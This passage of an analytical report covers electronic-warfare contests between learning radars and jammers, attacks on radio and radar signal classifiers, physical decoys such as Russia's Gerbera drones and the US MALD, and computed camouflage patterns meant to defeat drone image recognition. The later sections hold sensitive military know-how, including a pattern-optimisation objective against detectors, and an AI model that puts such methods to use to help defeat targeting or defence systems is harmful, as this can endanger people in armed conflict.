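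The jammer may also get few chances to learn. Haigh warns that a rare radar mode may be lethal before the jammer has observed it more than once. According to her slides, large neural networks cannot learn from a single example during a mission, so she suggests training the network beforehand and retraining only a small final part in flight.

Some systems that researchers label "cognitive" lack the judging and updating steps. *Cognitive Non-Coherent Jamming Techniques for Frequency Selective Attacks* (Rosamilia, Aubry and colleagues, 2025) describes a jammer that listens for friendly transmitters and leaves gaps in its noise at their frequencies. In a hardware test that sent the signals between programmable radio units, the gaps met the design requirements. This is useful for a force whose jammers interfere with its own equipment, as Lima sometimes does. But the jammer adapts only to its own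 side's transmissions and doesn't learn from how the enemy responds.

### The contest as a repeated game

Researchers usually describe the contest as a repeated game, with one round for each pulse. The state is whatever affects the next choice, such as the distance, the available power and both sides' recent actions. The radar's actions are the waveforms it can send, and the jammer's are the signals it can send back. Each side then receives a reward.

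For the radar, the reward normally depends on how far the echo stands out from noise and jamming. Liu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning an Opponent-aware Anti-jamming Strategy via Online Convex Optimization*, use the ratio

$$\text{SINR} = \frac{P_R}{P_0 + P_J \cdot m},$$

where $P_R$ is the power of the received echo, $P_0$ that of the background noise and $P_J$ that of the jamming. The factor $m$ is 1 if the two sides used the same frequency and 0 if they did not. In the simplest version, the jammer's reward is the radar's loss. Other designs add costs, as in *A Unified Anti-Jamming Design in Complex Environments Based on Cross-Modal Fusion* (2025), where the radar's reward also takes account of the cost of changing frequency. The radar can measure its ratio after every pulse, while the jammer has to infer its own reward from the radar's behaviour. All else equal, the radar should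 therefore learn faster.

A simple game with two frequencies shows why predictability is dangerous. Suppose the radar can use frequency A or B, and the jammer can cover only one of them. Before each pulse, both choose without knowing the other's choice. The radar scores 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they match.

A radar that alternates between A and B will score 0 once the jammer's software has found the pattern. Random order helps only a little if the radar favours one frequency. If it uses A on 70 per cent of pulses, the jammer can stay on A and limit the radar to an average of 0.3. If the radar uses A with probability $p$, a jammer that has learned $p$ can limit the average to the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. The radar does best with $p = 1/2$, because it then averages 0.5 whatever the jammer does, and the jammer gains nothing by learning. With $n$ equally good frequencies, choosing at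 random with equal probability guarantees the radar an average of $1 - 1/n$.

The answer is less obvious when the frequencies differ in quality. Suppose a clear pulse is worth 1 on A but only 0.5 on B, and the radar uses A for a fraction $p$ of its pulses. The radar scores $0.5(1-p)$ on average if the jammer covers A, and $p$ if it covers B. Its guaranteed score is highest where these are equal, at $p = 1/3$, which gives an average of 1/3. The radar should therefore use its better frequency for only a third of its pulses, because a capable jammer will cover that frequency two-thirds of the time.

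Random choice protects the radar but does not exploit a predictable jammer. If the jammer always covers A, a radar that stays on B scores 1, while one that chooses at random still scores 0.5. The example also assumes that the jammer chooses between A and B before it receives the pulse. Liu and colleagues point out that modern jammers can measure a radar's frequency within tens of nanoseconds, a small fraction of a typical pulse, so they can receive the start of a pulse and jam the rest. Their radar therefore changes frequency within the pulse. In one illustration, it sends four short parts at 6, 14, 14 and 22 MHz above a base frequency. The jammer covers 6, 6, 14 and 14 MHz, which spoils the first and third parts and leaves the other two clear.

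### A radar that learns its opponent's habits

Liu and colleagues wanted a radar that would find and exploit a jammer's habits quickly. With three frequencies and four parts to each pulse, it has 81 possible pulses. It starts with an equal probability for each, and after every round it reduces the probability of the pulses that would have done badly:

$$x_{n+1}(a) \propto x_n(a)\, e^{-\eta\, \ell_n(a)}.$$

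Here $x_n(a)$ is the probability of sending pulse $a$ in round $n$, $\ell_n(a)$ is the estimated cost of that pulse on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning.

The new radar improves on earlier methods by identifying the frequencies the jammer used and calculating how well each of the 81 pulses would have worked against them. A standard learner finds out only how well its own last pulse worked. The best version of the radar also counts what the jammer did after each recent sequence of moves and uses the counts to predict its next move.

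The team tested this in a signal-level simulation and averaged the results across 1,000 trials. The table gives the approximate number of pulses each learner needed before its echo was consistently about twice as strong as the noise and jamming combined.

| Simulated jammer | Radar that models its opponent | Standard online learner | Deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preferences | 8 | 9,000 | 40,000 |
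| Fixed rule based on the last two pulses | 1,200 | not reached | 200,000 |
| Partly random rule based on the last two pulses | 2,200 | not reached | 1.2 million |

At the simulated rate of 1,000 pulses a second, 2,200 pulses take 2.2 seconds and 1.2 million take 20 minutes. The difference matters in practice because an aircraft or missile could easily arrive within 20 minutes.

However, the jammers were easy opponents. The one with fixed preferences never jammed one of the three frequencies, so the radar only had to find that frequency and stay on it. The other two followed rules that never changed. The mathematical guarantee is also of little use for a short engagement. It weakens as the number of possible histories grows, and when a history includes both sides' last two pulses, there are at least $81^4$, or about 43 million. With that many histories, the guarantee becomes informative only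 after about 750 million pulses, or nearly nine days of continuous transmission. The simulated radar did far better than the guarantee implies, probably because few of those histories ever occurred.

A jammer that also learned would be much harder to model. As soon as the radar began to escape, the jammer could change its rule and make the radar's counts out of date. In the two-frequency game, the radar might move to B to escape jamming on A, the jammer would follow, the radar would return to A, and so on. Game theory shows that if both sides use suitable learning rules, their average behaviour approaches the random mixture calculated above, even though their moves may keep cycling. But the average may take many thousands of pulses to settle, and a missile engagement can be over in a minute.

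Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies that treat both sides as strategic players. Some of these use neural fictitious self-play, in which each simulated player learns to respond to the other's average past behaviour. The jammers in Liu and colleagues' own study do not learn, so "learning" in the title of such a study can mean that only one side learns, while the other follows a script.

### Working out a radar's goals, and hiding them

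A jammer may not need to predict each pulse if it can infer the radar's objective. For example, if a radar gives up a lot of precision in other measurements to measure speed accurately, a false speed is probably the best deception.

Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?*, use a method that economists developed to infer shoppers' tastes from what they buy at different prices. In their model, an aircraft manoeuvres to provoke a response from the radar. The manoeuvre sets a "price" on precision in each direction, since sharp movement makes tracking harder. With prices $\alpha_k$ in round $k$, the radar picks the precisions $\beta_k$ that best serve its goal $u$ within a budget:

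$$\max_{\beta}\; u(\beta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \alpha_k \cdot \beta \le 1.$$

The adversary knows the prices and observes the choices, but does not know $u$. It looks for numbers $u_k$ and positive numbers $\lambda_k$ that satisfy

$$u_s \le u_k + \lambda_k\, \alpha_k \cdot (\beta_s - \beta_k)$$

for every pair of rounds $s$ and $k$. If such numbers exist, the radar's choices are consistent with a single goal, and the full set of solutions describes the goals that it might have. If none exist, no single goal of the usual kind (one in which more precision is always better) can explain the choices.

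Suppose the radar's goal is $\sqrt{\beta_1} + \sqrt{\beta_2}$, which gives equal weight to precision in two directions. In the first round the prices are 1 and 0.5, and the radar's best choice is about (0.33, 1.33). In the second round the prices swap, and the best choice becomes about (1.33, 0.33). The adversary finds the two choices consistent and can begin to narrow down the goal.

Now suppose the radar chooses (0.9, 0.2) in the first round and (0.2, 0.9) in the second, each time taking more of the direction that uses more budget per unit. Each choice uses the whole budget, although the other would have used only 0.65. The first round therefore implies that the radar prefers (0.9, 0.2), and the second implies the opposite, so no single goal fits and the adversary's test fails. But the radar's score drops by nearly a fifth, from about 1.73 to 1.40.

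Pattanayak and colleagues look for a way to disguise a radar's goal while sacrificing less performance. They measure the margin by which the true goal passes the adversary's test, then reduce that margin to a chosen fraction of its original size with the smallest possible loss of performance. The goal may still pass, but only narrowly, so the adversary has little reason to favour it over the alternatives. An adversary with noisy measurements has to use a statistical test, and the radar then chooses its actions to make the adversary more likely to conclude, wrongly, that the radar has no consistent goal.

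In numerical experiments with sequences of 50 manoeuvres, radars gained a large amount of concealment by giving up a little performance. This held both for a radar adapting its waveform and for one dividing its beam among several targets. The performance lost depended heavily on the goal, and one of the two waveform goals needed deviations about a tenth the size of those the other needed. *Meta-Cognition. An Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Cognitive Radars* (2022) reached the same general conclusion.

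The main weakness of these studies is that the adversary does not know about the disguise. An adversary that suspected it could look closely at the goals that barely pass the test, which would include the radar's true goal. *How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021), an early version of the work, listed the informed adversary as a problem for future work, and the 2022 paper leaves it open. The radar may have to vary its disguise at random, for the same reason that it varies its frequency.

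### Small signals that mislead a classifier

An attacker can also target the classifying step. A small computed signal can mislead a network that classifies radio signals, just as a computed marking can mislead an image classifier. The attacker works out which slight change to the received signal would most increase the network's error, and transmits that change instead of ordinary noise.

*Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (Sadeghi and Larsson, 2018) describes an early attack on a network that sorts communication signals into 11 types of modulation, which are ways of encoding information on a radio wave. With full knowledge of the network and the incoming signal, an attacker could make the network misclassify every signal by adding a perturbation no stronger than the background noise. A single perturbation computed for use against any signal halved the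 network's accuracy at a tenth of the signal's power, and did far more damage than random noise of the same power. It worked almost as well when computed on a different network and shifted randomly in time, so an attacker would not need a copy of the target network or exact timing.

The researchers produced these results by adding the perturbations on a computer to a public dataset of communication signals, without using a transmitter, antenna or radar. The network also had no defences. *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification* (2024) used the same data and network, and found that letting the classifier reject suspicious inputs and changing its training protected it considerably.

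*Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (Xing, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from China's National University of Defense Technology, applies the idea to radar. It describes an attack on the classifier a radar uses to recognise what type of jamming it faces. If the radar gets the type wrong, it may choose the wrong countermeasure. The jammer adds a small perturbation to the false echoes it already sends. This perturbation has to mislead the classifier without spoiling the echo's match to the radar's own pulse, because a poor match would weaken the false target and raise the noise level enough to give the jammer away.

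The team computed perturbations on one network and tried them on others, in 72 pairings of nine networks. When the attacker had no access to the target network, their method succeeded on average 10.36 per cent more often than the best earlier one. This figure compares two attacks and does not measure how often either would work against a radar in service. In simulation, the perturbation did not weaken the false echoes, and the noise stayed within the radar's tolerance even after the researchers added errors in timing, phase and signal strength. The simulation was more realistic than the 2018 test, but it still sent no signal through the air. The attacker also has to know the format of the radar network's input data, which an enemy would keep secret if it could.

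### Whether such systems already fight each other

Two learning systems can fight each other only if both sides have fielded them, and the public record does not clearly show that either side has. In 2010 DARPA began Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare to counter battlefield radios and the phones that set off roadside bombs. The programme sought a network of jammers that would detect a new signal, learn to jam it and assess the result in the field. In 2012 DARPA started Adaptive Radar Countermeasures, aimed at programmable radars with unknown behaviour. *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2025) recounts both programmes and reports that some cognitive tools have reached testing and evaluation, but are not yet fully integrated or in operational use.

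This admission is fairly credible because the article is otherwise enthusiastic about the technology, though its writer may not know about secret systems. Its examples of current work are also modest. In 2024 the US Air Force gave the Southwest Research Institute a $6.4 million contract for algorithms that group millions of radar pulses and pick out signals missing from the threat libraries. These would improve the classifying step but would not amount to a jammer that invents and tests its own techniques in combat. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, many large American programmes still rely on traditional designs.

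In JED's account, Haigh considers acquisition rules, slow contracting and barriers between the services bigger obstacles than any gap in the science. Her example is CESMO, a NATO standard for sharing observations of the spectrum in real time. The United States has largely failed to adopt it, and she says many American practitioners have never heard of it.

Haigh spent decades in the industry, at firms including Raytheon BBN and L3Harris, so she is well placed to know about these delays. She also advises on the technology for a living, which gives her some reason to present it as ready. In her slides, she describes problems that faster contracting would not solve, such as learning from a single observation, and says that testers must validate how a system learns because the learned model will change after deployment. Air forces that approve a jammer after trials cannot be sure how it will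 behave an hour into a mission, so some of their caution is probably reasonable. Haigh recommends moving in small steps, from lookup tables through adaptive systems to fully cognitive ones.

The *People's Daily* claim of active deployment is unsupported, so it does not establish that China uses jammers that learn either. Secret use remains possible on any side, and outsiders would find it hard to recognise. On a recording, a jammer that works through a list of stored techniques whenever the radar changes could look much like one that learns. To tell them apart, an observer would need evidence that the jammer used a technique nobody had loaded beforehand, or that it improved with repeated encounters.

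## Decoys that imitate real weapons and vehicles

Physical decoys are common in war. According to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026), Russia launched 5,131 long-range drones at Ukraine in December 2025, and about 2,070 of them were decoys. A decoy drone mainly has to fool radar for one flight, while a dummy vehicle on the ground may have to fool several kinds of sensor for days.

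### What a decoy has to copy

An inflatable tank with the right outline may fool someone studying an aerial photograph. It is much less convincing to an enemy who also has a heat camera, a radar or a radio receiver, because the right outline does not give it a real tank's heat, radar echo or radio transmissions.

| Signature | How a decoy can imitate it | What may expose the decoy |
|---|---|---|
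| Shape and surface | Inflatable or wooden body, paint | Wrong texture, shadows or proportions |
| Heat | Heaters at the engine and exhaust | Warmth that never changes, or fabric that cools too fast |
| Radar echo | Metal-coated fabric, reflectors | One bright spot where a real vehicle has many |
| Radio emissions | Working transmitters | Traffic that repeats or gets no reply |
| Sound | Loudspeakers | Engine noise that does not match the movement |
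| Motion | Motors, or flight at a realistic speed | Wrong speed, or no movement at all |
| Behaviour over time | People and vehicles that come and go | No tracks, no supplies, no reaction to an attack |

Robitaille (2025), in a paper for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders, says that the heat from decoys is often inconsistent or does not change as a real vehicle's would. A tank weighing tens of tonnes warms slowly in the morning and stays warm after sunset, while thin fabric follows the air temperature within minutes. A heater can imitate a running engine, but software that compares thermal images from noon and midnight could flag a vehicle that has not moved and whose engine area is equally hot in both.

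Metal-coated fabric can fool a radar that measures only echo strength, because it can return as strong an echo as a vehicle. Synthetic aperture radar combines echoes gathered along a flight path into a detailed image that shows where on the object each echo comes from. A real launcher might have bright spots at its wheels, cab and tubes, and automatic target recognition software can compare their pattern with known examples. Some optical sensors can distinguish painted fabric from painted steel by comparing reflected light in hundreds of narrow bands. Robitaille notes that these sensors are still experimental and too expensive for wide use on drones.

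Suppose a dummy launcher passes a camera check 90 per cent of the time, a heat check 50 per cent and a radar check 40 per cent. If the enemy requires all three and the checks are independent, the dummy passes 18 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4). A better heater that raises the heat figure to 90 per cent lifts the total to about 32 per cent. If the enemy fires on the camera image alone, the dummy passes 90 per cent of the time and the heater adds nothing. A designer therefore needs to know which sensors the enemy checks before firing. Combining the readings, known as sensor fusion, protects an attacker only if there is time to wait for the result.

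A decoy that copies every signature can still fail because of its location or behavior. Robitaille recalls that in the 1999 Kosovo war the Serbian army placed some decoys, which included inflatable bridges, where there were no roads. Software that examines a small image of a bridge could miss this mistake, which anyone with a map could catch. Real launchers also drive away after firing and receive fuel and ammunition. The firm GaardTech makes robotic decoys that imitate the movements of combat vehicles.

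A radio signal can sometimes act as a decoy without any physical object. An essay in War on the Rocks recounts how, in January 2025, a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk needed to know who held a trench. The author pretended to be in the trench and radioed for help, knowing that the Russians were listening. Two minutes later, a drone's heat camera showed two soldiers and an apparent prisoner coming out of a bunker to search the trench, which revealed that the Russians held the position. Because the call deceived people, the episode is little evidence of how software would have responded.

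### Russia's Gerbera and Parodiya drones

Defenders can check far fewer details on a drone flying at night. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* reports that Russia has mixed two types of cheap decoy, the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya, among its armed Shahed-136 drones (built in Russia as the Geran-2) since at least late July 2024. *Operation False Target*, a November 2024 Associated Press investigation titled after the Russian code name, quotes a person familiar with the production who said the aim was to create "complete uncertainty" about which drones were weapons.

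The decoys carry a Luneburg lens, a ball whose material bends radio waves more strongly at the centre than at the edge. If the ball has radius $a$, the ideal refractive index at distance $r$ from the centre is

$$n(r) = \sqrt{2 - \left(\frac{r}{a}\right)^2}.$$

Waves from the radar converge on a point at the back of the ball. A metal coating there reflects them, and the ball sends them back the way they came. A plain metal ball would scatter them in all directions. For an ideal lens that is large compared with the radar's wavelength $\lambda$, the radar cross-section is

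$$\sigma = \frac{4\pi^3 a^4}{\lambda^2}.$$

At a wavelength of 3 cm, a lens 20 cm across has a radar cross-section of about 14 square metres, compared with 0.03 square metres for a plain metal ball of the same size. At 10 cm the figure falls to about 1.2 square metres, and at a metre the lens contributes very little, so a second radar with a longer wavelength might in principle expose the decoy. Real lenses lose some of the energy, and a crude one may lose a lot.

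The lens seems to work well enough in practice. Geekweek's *Rosja "zalewa" nimi Ukrainę. Mają oślepić systemy przeciwlotnicze* reported that Ukrainian specialists examined a decoy recovered from a reservoir in Kyiv and found a 3D-printed ball partly covered in aluminium foil. Radar had indicated a Geran-2, which weighs about 200 kg, but one person could carry the decoy on a shoulder. Yurii Ihnat, a spokesman for Ukraine's air force, told Associated Press that each drone was "just a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude. A Ukrainian sharpshooter said his unit learned what a drone contained only after shooting it down.

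If crews can't tell the types apart in flight, counts of decoys probably rely on wreckage and on estimates of Russian production, and the reported shares vary accordingly. Associated Press's sources said in November 2024 that decoys made up more than half of the drones. Ihnat put them at about 40 per cent in October 2025, according to Ukrinform's *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*, and Anokhin's figures for that December give the same share. For May 2026, Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) reported 30 to 40 per cent. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026) gives 35 to 40 per cent for large attacks, and says Russia planned to build about 60,000 attack drones and 50,000 decoys during the year.

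Estimates of the Gerbera's price differ even more. Frontliner puts it at $2,000 to $3,000, compared with $50,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed. El HuffPost's *Otra señal del rearme tecnológico ruso* cites Ukrainian estimates from 2024 of around $10,000.

Jamming could once have helped defenders guess which drones were the cheaper decoys, because a decoy with a basic navigation antenna might wander off while the drones around it flew on. But Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian adviser who described how jammed Shaheds behave, has since found Gerbera decoys with 12-element antennas of the kind that Russia developed to resist jamming. He takes this mainly as a sign that Russia is producing more antennas. The antennas also make jammed decoys behave more like the weapons they accompany.

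Speed is harder to imitate. Russia's newer jet-powered Geran-4 flies roughly three times as fast as the Geran-2, according to Welsch (2026) in *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol XIX*, and the small propeller-driven Gerbera cannot keep up. A contact moving at 500 km/h is therefore very unlikely to be a Gerbera. In the week of 22 to 28 November 2026, jets made up 1,126 of just over 1,900 drones. According to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*, Ukraine's General Staff said it stopped 77 per cent of the jets and 91 per cent of the slower Shaheds and decoys. Speed apparently protected the jets better than decoys protected the older Shaheds.

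A jet-powered decoy would restore the uncertainty. Ukraine reportedly has some that look like missiles on Russian radar, but the source, Dagens' *Russia faces a new challenge as Ukraine reveals clever strategy*, is a third-hand account of a CNN broadcast.

### The American decoy over Iran

The US Miniature Air-Launched Decoy, or MALD, has a more difficult job because it must pass for a fighter or bomber on radars that can analyse an echo in detail. An aircraft releases it, and it flies ahead, powered by its own jet engine. Its electronics record the enemy radar's pulses and send back altered copies, as a deception jammer does.

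BGR's *This US Decoy System Tricks Enemy Radars Into Showing Fighter Jets* relies on a Boeing patent to describe how the decoy alters radar echoes, because the decoy's design is secret. Copies of the radar pulse sent back with slightly different delays make the echo longer. To imitate a fighter 15 metres long, the delays need to differ by only a tenth of a microsecond. Other changes reproduce the flicker from a jet engine's spinning blades and the way the brightest part of the echo shifts as a large aircraft moves. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the decoy also copies aircraft flight profiles, so its motion matches its apparent size.

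This realism is expensive. Under an older contract reported by the magazine, the US Air Force paid $81.7 million for 202 decoys with an added jammer, or about $404,000 each. Under another, reported in Shephard Media's *Raytheon receives contract to produce MALD missiles*, it paid $96.1 million for 250, or about $384,000 each. One MALD therefore costs about as much as 40 Gerberas at $10,000 each, but far less than a fighter and its pilot.

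Evidence that the United States used the decoy over Iran appeared in September 2026. Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying*, called the wreckage "the clearest evidence yet" of its use there. The Iranian outlet Tabnak, in *طعمهای در آسمان؛ MALD-J چگونه رادارها را به اشتباه میاندازد؟*, treated the use only as a claim and warned readers to separate what the decoy can do from proof of what it did. Wreckage is good evidence that a decoy flew, but it doesn't show how many radars tracked it or whether anyone fired a missile at it.

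The decoys may have been used to collect intelligence as well as to draw fire, because an air-defence radar that switches on to follow one reveals its position and the signals it uses. Iran claimed in October to have recovered an American target drone intact. In *Let's Talk About The U.S. Target Drone Iran Claims To Have Recovered*, Trevithick (2026) suggested that such a drone could be used to provoke Iran's defences and so collect intelligence on them. A decoy used this way only has to be convincing enough for the crew to turn on the radar.

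Raytheon calls its MALD decoy "battle-tested" in *A new day dawns for the MALD® decoy* (2026), but the company is also seeking orders to restart production. When Raytheon made a similar claim years earlier, Air & Space Forces Magazine asked the Air Force for details. The service refused on the grounds that publishing them would make the decoy less effective. That reason is plausible, but the refusal leaves outsiders without any measure of how well the decoy works.

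### Making weapons look like decoys

A defender who learns to recognise decoys can save ammunition by ignoring them, but the attacker can respond by arming a few. Raytheon says engineers can replace the MALD's nose with a warhead, and Ukraine's military intelligence agency has described a larger Gerbera-2 with a 25 kg warhead and a range of 1,200 km, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks*. *P1-SUN interceptors shoot down "Gerberas" carrying FPV drones on board* reports that Ukrainian crews have also filmed Gerberas carrying small attack drones on their backs. Even if a classifier labels every Gerbera correctly, the crew might still not know which ones are dangerous.

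Much of the theory of decoys comes from the dispute over defences against nuclear missiles. A long-range missile releases its warhead above the atmosphere, where it coasts for many minutes. Without air resistance, a light decoy balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead, so the defender can learn very little from their motion. The balloon slows sharply when it re-enters the atmosphere, but a defence designed to intercept in space has to fire well before then.

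*Countermeasures*, a report by Andrew Sessler and colleagues published in 2000 by the Union of Concerned Scientists and MIT's Security Studies Program, argued that an attacker could hide a warhead among decoys without making convincing copies of it. The attacker could put the warhead inside a metal-coated balloon and release it among many empty ones. Radar would detect only the balloons, and small heaters could make the empty ones as warm as the one holding the warhead. The attacker could also give each balloon a slightly different shape and temperature, so that the defender could not tell which differences came from the warhead. The report called this anti-simulation and argued that any country able to build a long-range nuclear missile could do it.

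Suppose the defender faces ten such balloons and has five interceptors, each of which destroys its target 80 per cent of the time. If it fires them at five different balloons chosen at random, its chance of destroying the warhead is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40 per cent. If its sensors could rule out five empty balloons, the chance would double to 80 per cent. Discrimination would help as much here as doubling the number of interceptors.

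The American Physical Society's 2025 study, *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, examined defence against a small number of relatively simple missiles. It concluded that engineers had solved few of the main problems and that many would probably remain for at least another 15 years.

Supporters of missile defence reply that the balloons are harder to build than critics assume. The balloons must inflate in space, separate cleanly from the missile and work as designed on the first attempt. A country with few warheads would take a large risk by relying on untested balloons, but testing them would let American sensors observe how they behave. Supporters also expect newer radars, together with infrared sensors on the interceptor, to find differences that a single sensor would miss.

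The critics have the stronger argument on physics, because the defender has to find a difference that the attacker has hidden. The supporters' point about testing is also serious, especially for a country with little experience. Nobody has fired a nuclear missile at a defended country, and the United States keeps most details of its decoy tests secret, so public evidence cannot show how large the practical difficulties would be.

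### What each side pays

Shooting down a cheap decoy can be expensive. According to War on the Rocks, a Gerbera decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western air-defence missile costs several hundred thousand to several million dollars. Ukraine's Sting interceptor drone, however, costs only about $2,500. The price of the American guided rocket in the table comes from Small Wars Journal's *The MQ-9 Gets Cheaper Teeth* (2026).

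| Weapon fired at a $10,000 decoy | Price of one shot | Defender's cost for each dollar spent on the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Air-defence missile | $1 million | $100 |
| Laser-guided rocket | $25,000–40,000 | $2.50–4.00 |
| Sting interceptor drone | $2,500 | $0.25 |

A Gerbera decoy costs more than three Sting interceptors, so the side that launches it spends more than the side that shoots it down with Stings. At Frontliner's lower price for the Gerbera, the two sides spend about the same.

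Cheap interceptors also make it less important to know which drones are armed. If 60 per cent of contacts are armed and an interceptor always hits, firing is worthwhile when an armed drone would do more damage than the interceptor's price divided by 0.6. That threshold is about $1.7 million for the expensive missile but only about $4,200 for a Sting. Almost any warhead heading for a city could do more than $4,200 of damage, so a crew with Stings can fire without first working out whether the drone is armed.

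A decoy can be worth using even when it costs more than the weapon that destroys it. Suppose Russia sends 60 armed drones and Ukraine has 80 Stings ready, each of which destroys one drone. Ukraine stops all 60. Now suppose Russia adds 40 decoys at $10,000 each. Ukraine cannot tell them apart from the armed drones, so it destroys 80 of the 100 at random, and on average 12 armed drones get through. The decoys cost $400,000 and the 80 Stings cost $200,000. But if Russia had instead spent the $400,000 on eight more armed drones at $50,000 each, Ukraine would have stopped all 68.

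The result depends on how many interceptors Ukraine can launch in time. If Ukraine has 100 Stings ready, nothing gets through, and Russia has spent $400,000 to make Ukraine use 40 extra Stings worth $100,000. Decoys are therefore most useful when the defender is short of interceptors, crews or time. Frontliner expects Russia to time its winter attacks so that missiles and drones reach the same city together, when the defence has least to spare.

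The same reasoning applies on the ground. Let $c$ be the price of a decoy, $q$ the probability that the enemy fires at it, $m$ the cost of what the enemy fires, and $B$ the value of anything else the decoy achieves. It pays when

$$q\,m + B > c.$$

An inflatable vehicle costs at least $10,000, according to War on the Rocks, while an attack drone with a heat camera cost about $2,500 in 2024. If the enemy is certain to fire one such drone at a $10,000 dummy, the dummy is worth its price only if $B$, the expected reduction in losses of real equipment, exceeds $7,500. For a launcher worth $3 million, the dummy would meet that condition if it reduced the launcher's chance of destruction by just over a quarter of a percentage point. However, $B$ can be negative, because a dummy placed too close to the launcher may attract drones that then find the real one.

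Good measurements of $B$ are scarce. Robitaille cites an American field manual, which reports that camouflage and decoys "greatly reduced correct target attacks" in US military studies of the 1980s and 1990s, but the quotation gives no figure. He also repeats a Chinese military claim that decoys can raise the survival of forces by up to 40 per cent, without saying how anyone measured it. Ukraine's Third Army Corps credited deception with much of its success in Operation Vivaldi, which retook the settlement of Nove in September 2026. The corps also says it disrupted about 20,000 Russian drones with electronic warfare, so we cannot tell from its account how much the false signatures contributed.

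The War on the Rocks article sets a stricter cost target for decoys meant only to use up cheap drones. A basic attack drone now costs about $400 without its sensor and explosive, and the article calls for radio-emitting decoys that cost a fraction of that. Its author found no documented use of decoys that cheap. He also founded Fog Defence, which develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in the demand for them.

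### Decoys aimed at automated targeting

In the Chinese exercise at Zhurihe, Red's decoys drew fire that exposed Blue's guns. If each dummy gun helped Red find a real one, it could have been worth many times its price, a benefit that a comparison of prices would miss. Defense One adds that plumes rose from the supposedly destroyed batteries, which seemed to confirm Blue's success until the exercise controllers stopped the action.

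The controllers could have tested how far the decoys had fooled Blue's software, rather than its commanders, by giving the software the same scene with and without the decoys and comparing the labels. Chinese units also practise telling real targets from false ones. In August 2023, an air force drone regiment added both to its drills and made its pilots sort them.

Reports from November 2026 describe Russian dummies apparently meant to fool machine vision. UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* (2026), relaying a Moscow Times report, describes pickup trucks with uniformed mannequins and mock machine guns beside roads in occupied Ukraine. The trucks imitate the mobile teams Russia uses to shoot down drones. Other mannequins sit in small roadside shelters. Russian military bloggers say Ukraine attacks traffic on these roads with Hornet-2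 drones, which can identify targets on their own.

UNN says the mannequins are probably meant for such drones, but that there is no reliable data on their effect. They copy shape and clothing, but the report does not mention heaters, movement or radio traffic, so a drone with a heat camera might ignore them, while one that relies on an ordinary camera might not. They could also fool human pilots, or lead Ukrainian planners to route drones around a gun that does not exist. A useful test would compare how often drones attack the dummies and real teams on similar roads, and record whether software or a pilot chose each target.

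The War on the Rocks article suggests that new decoys can fool automated classifiers briefly, until the enemy collects examples and retrains the software. Even a decoy that the software eventually rejects might take up processing capacity or an analyst's attention. The article calls both effects hypotheses because armies do not publish their classifiers' decisions. Retraining is also less useful if some decoys are armed, since the software may learn to recognise a type of drone without learning whether it carries a warhead.

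## Surface patterns that defeat image classifiers

An army can also change the surface of a real vehicle so that the enemy's software fails to recognise it. In June 2026, photographs began to circulate showing Russian military trucks in occupied Ukraine painted in bold black and white stripes. The stripes make the trucks easier for a person to see, but analysts think the Russians intended them to defeat the image-recognition software in Ukrainian drones.

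### Unfamiliar markings and computed patterns

Stripes may mislead a classifier simply because they are unusual. If the classifier was trained on pictures of green trucks, a striped truck is out of distribution and its score is hard to predict. Whoever paints the truck doesn't need to know anything about the enemy's software, but can't be confident that the stripes will work. The classifier may still label the truck correctly from its outline, wheels and shadow.

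To make an adversarial pattern, designers start with a copy of the enemy's classifier, or a substitute they trained themselves, and use a computer to search for the markings that most reduce its score for "truck". The result may look like meaningless blotches to a person. In 2017, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made a plastic turtle with a shell pattern that led a classifier to label it a rifle, according to an Economist article that Infobae republished in Spanish.

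A pattern that works in one photograph may fail as soon as the camera moves. Designers therefore look for the pattern with the lowest average detection score over many views:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta \in D} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\, s\big(A(x,\delta,t)\big)\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is the vehicle in its surroundings, and $\delta$ is a candidate pattern from the set $D$ of patterns that someone could make. $D$ excludes colours that no paint can reproduce and panels too big for the vehicle to carry. The variable $t$ is one combination of viewing conditions, such as a particular angle, distance and light, and $T$ describes how often each combination occurs. $A$ is the image that a camera would record under those conditions, and $s$ is the detector's score for a vehicle in that image. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the conditions, and $\arg\min$ picks the pattern that minimises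 this average.

A pattern with a lower average score can be easier to detect. Suppose the software reports a vehicle whenever the score reaches 0.5, and a drone is equally likely to approach from the front, the side or above. Pattern A scores 0.05 from the front and side but 0.95 from above, an average of 0.35. Pattern B scores 0.40 from every direction. A designer using the formula would choose A, although the software would detect it from above and would never detect B. A drone that circles its target will soon reach A's weak angle, so the vehicle's owner may care more about the worst view than about the average.

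An experiment could separate the effect of a computed pattern from that of unfamiliar colours. Researchers would paint one vehicle with the computed pattern and another in the same colours arranged at random. If the software missed both about equally often, the unusual colours would explain the result. If it missed only the one with the computed pattern, the arrangement would matter.

### Striped trucks and tyres on wings

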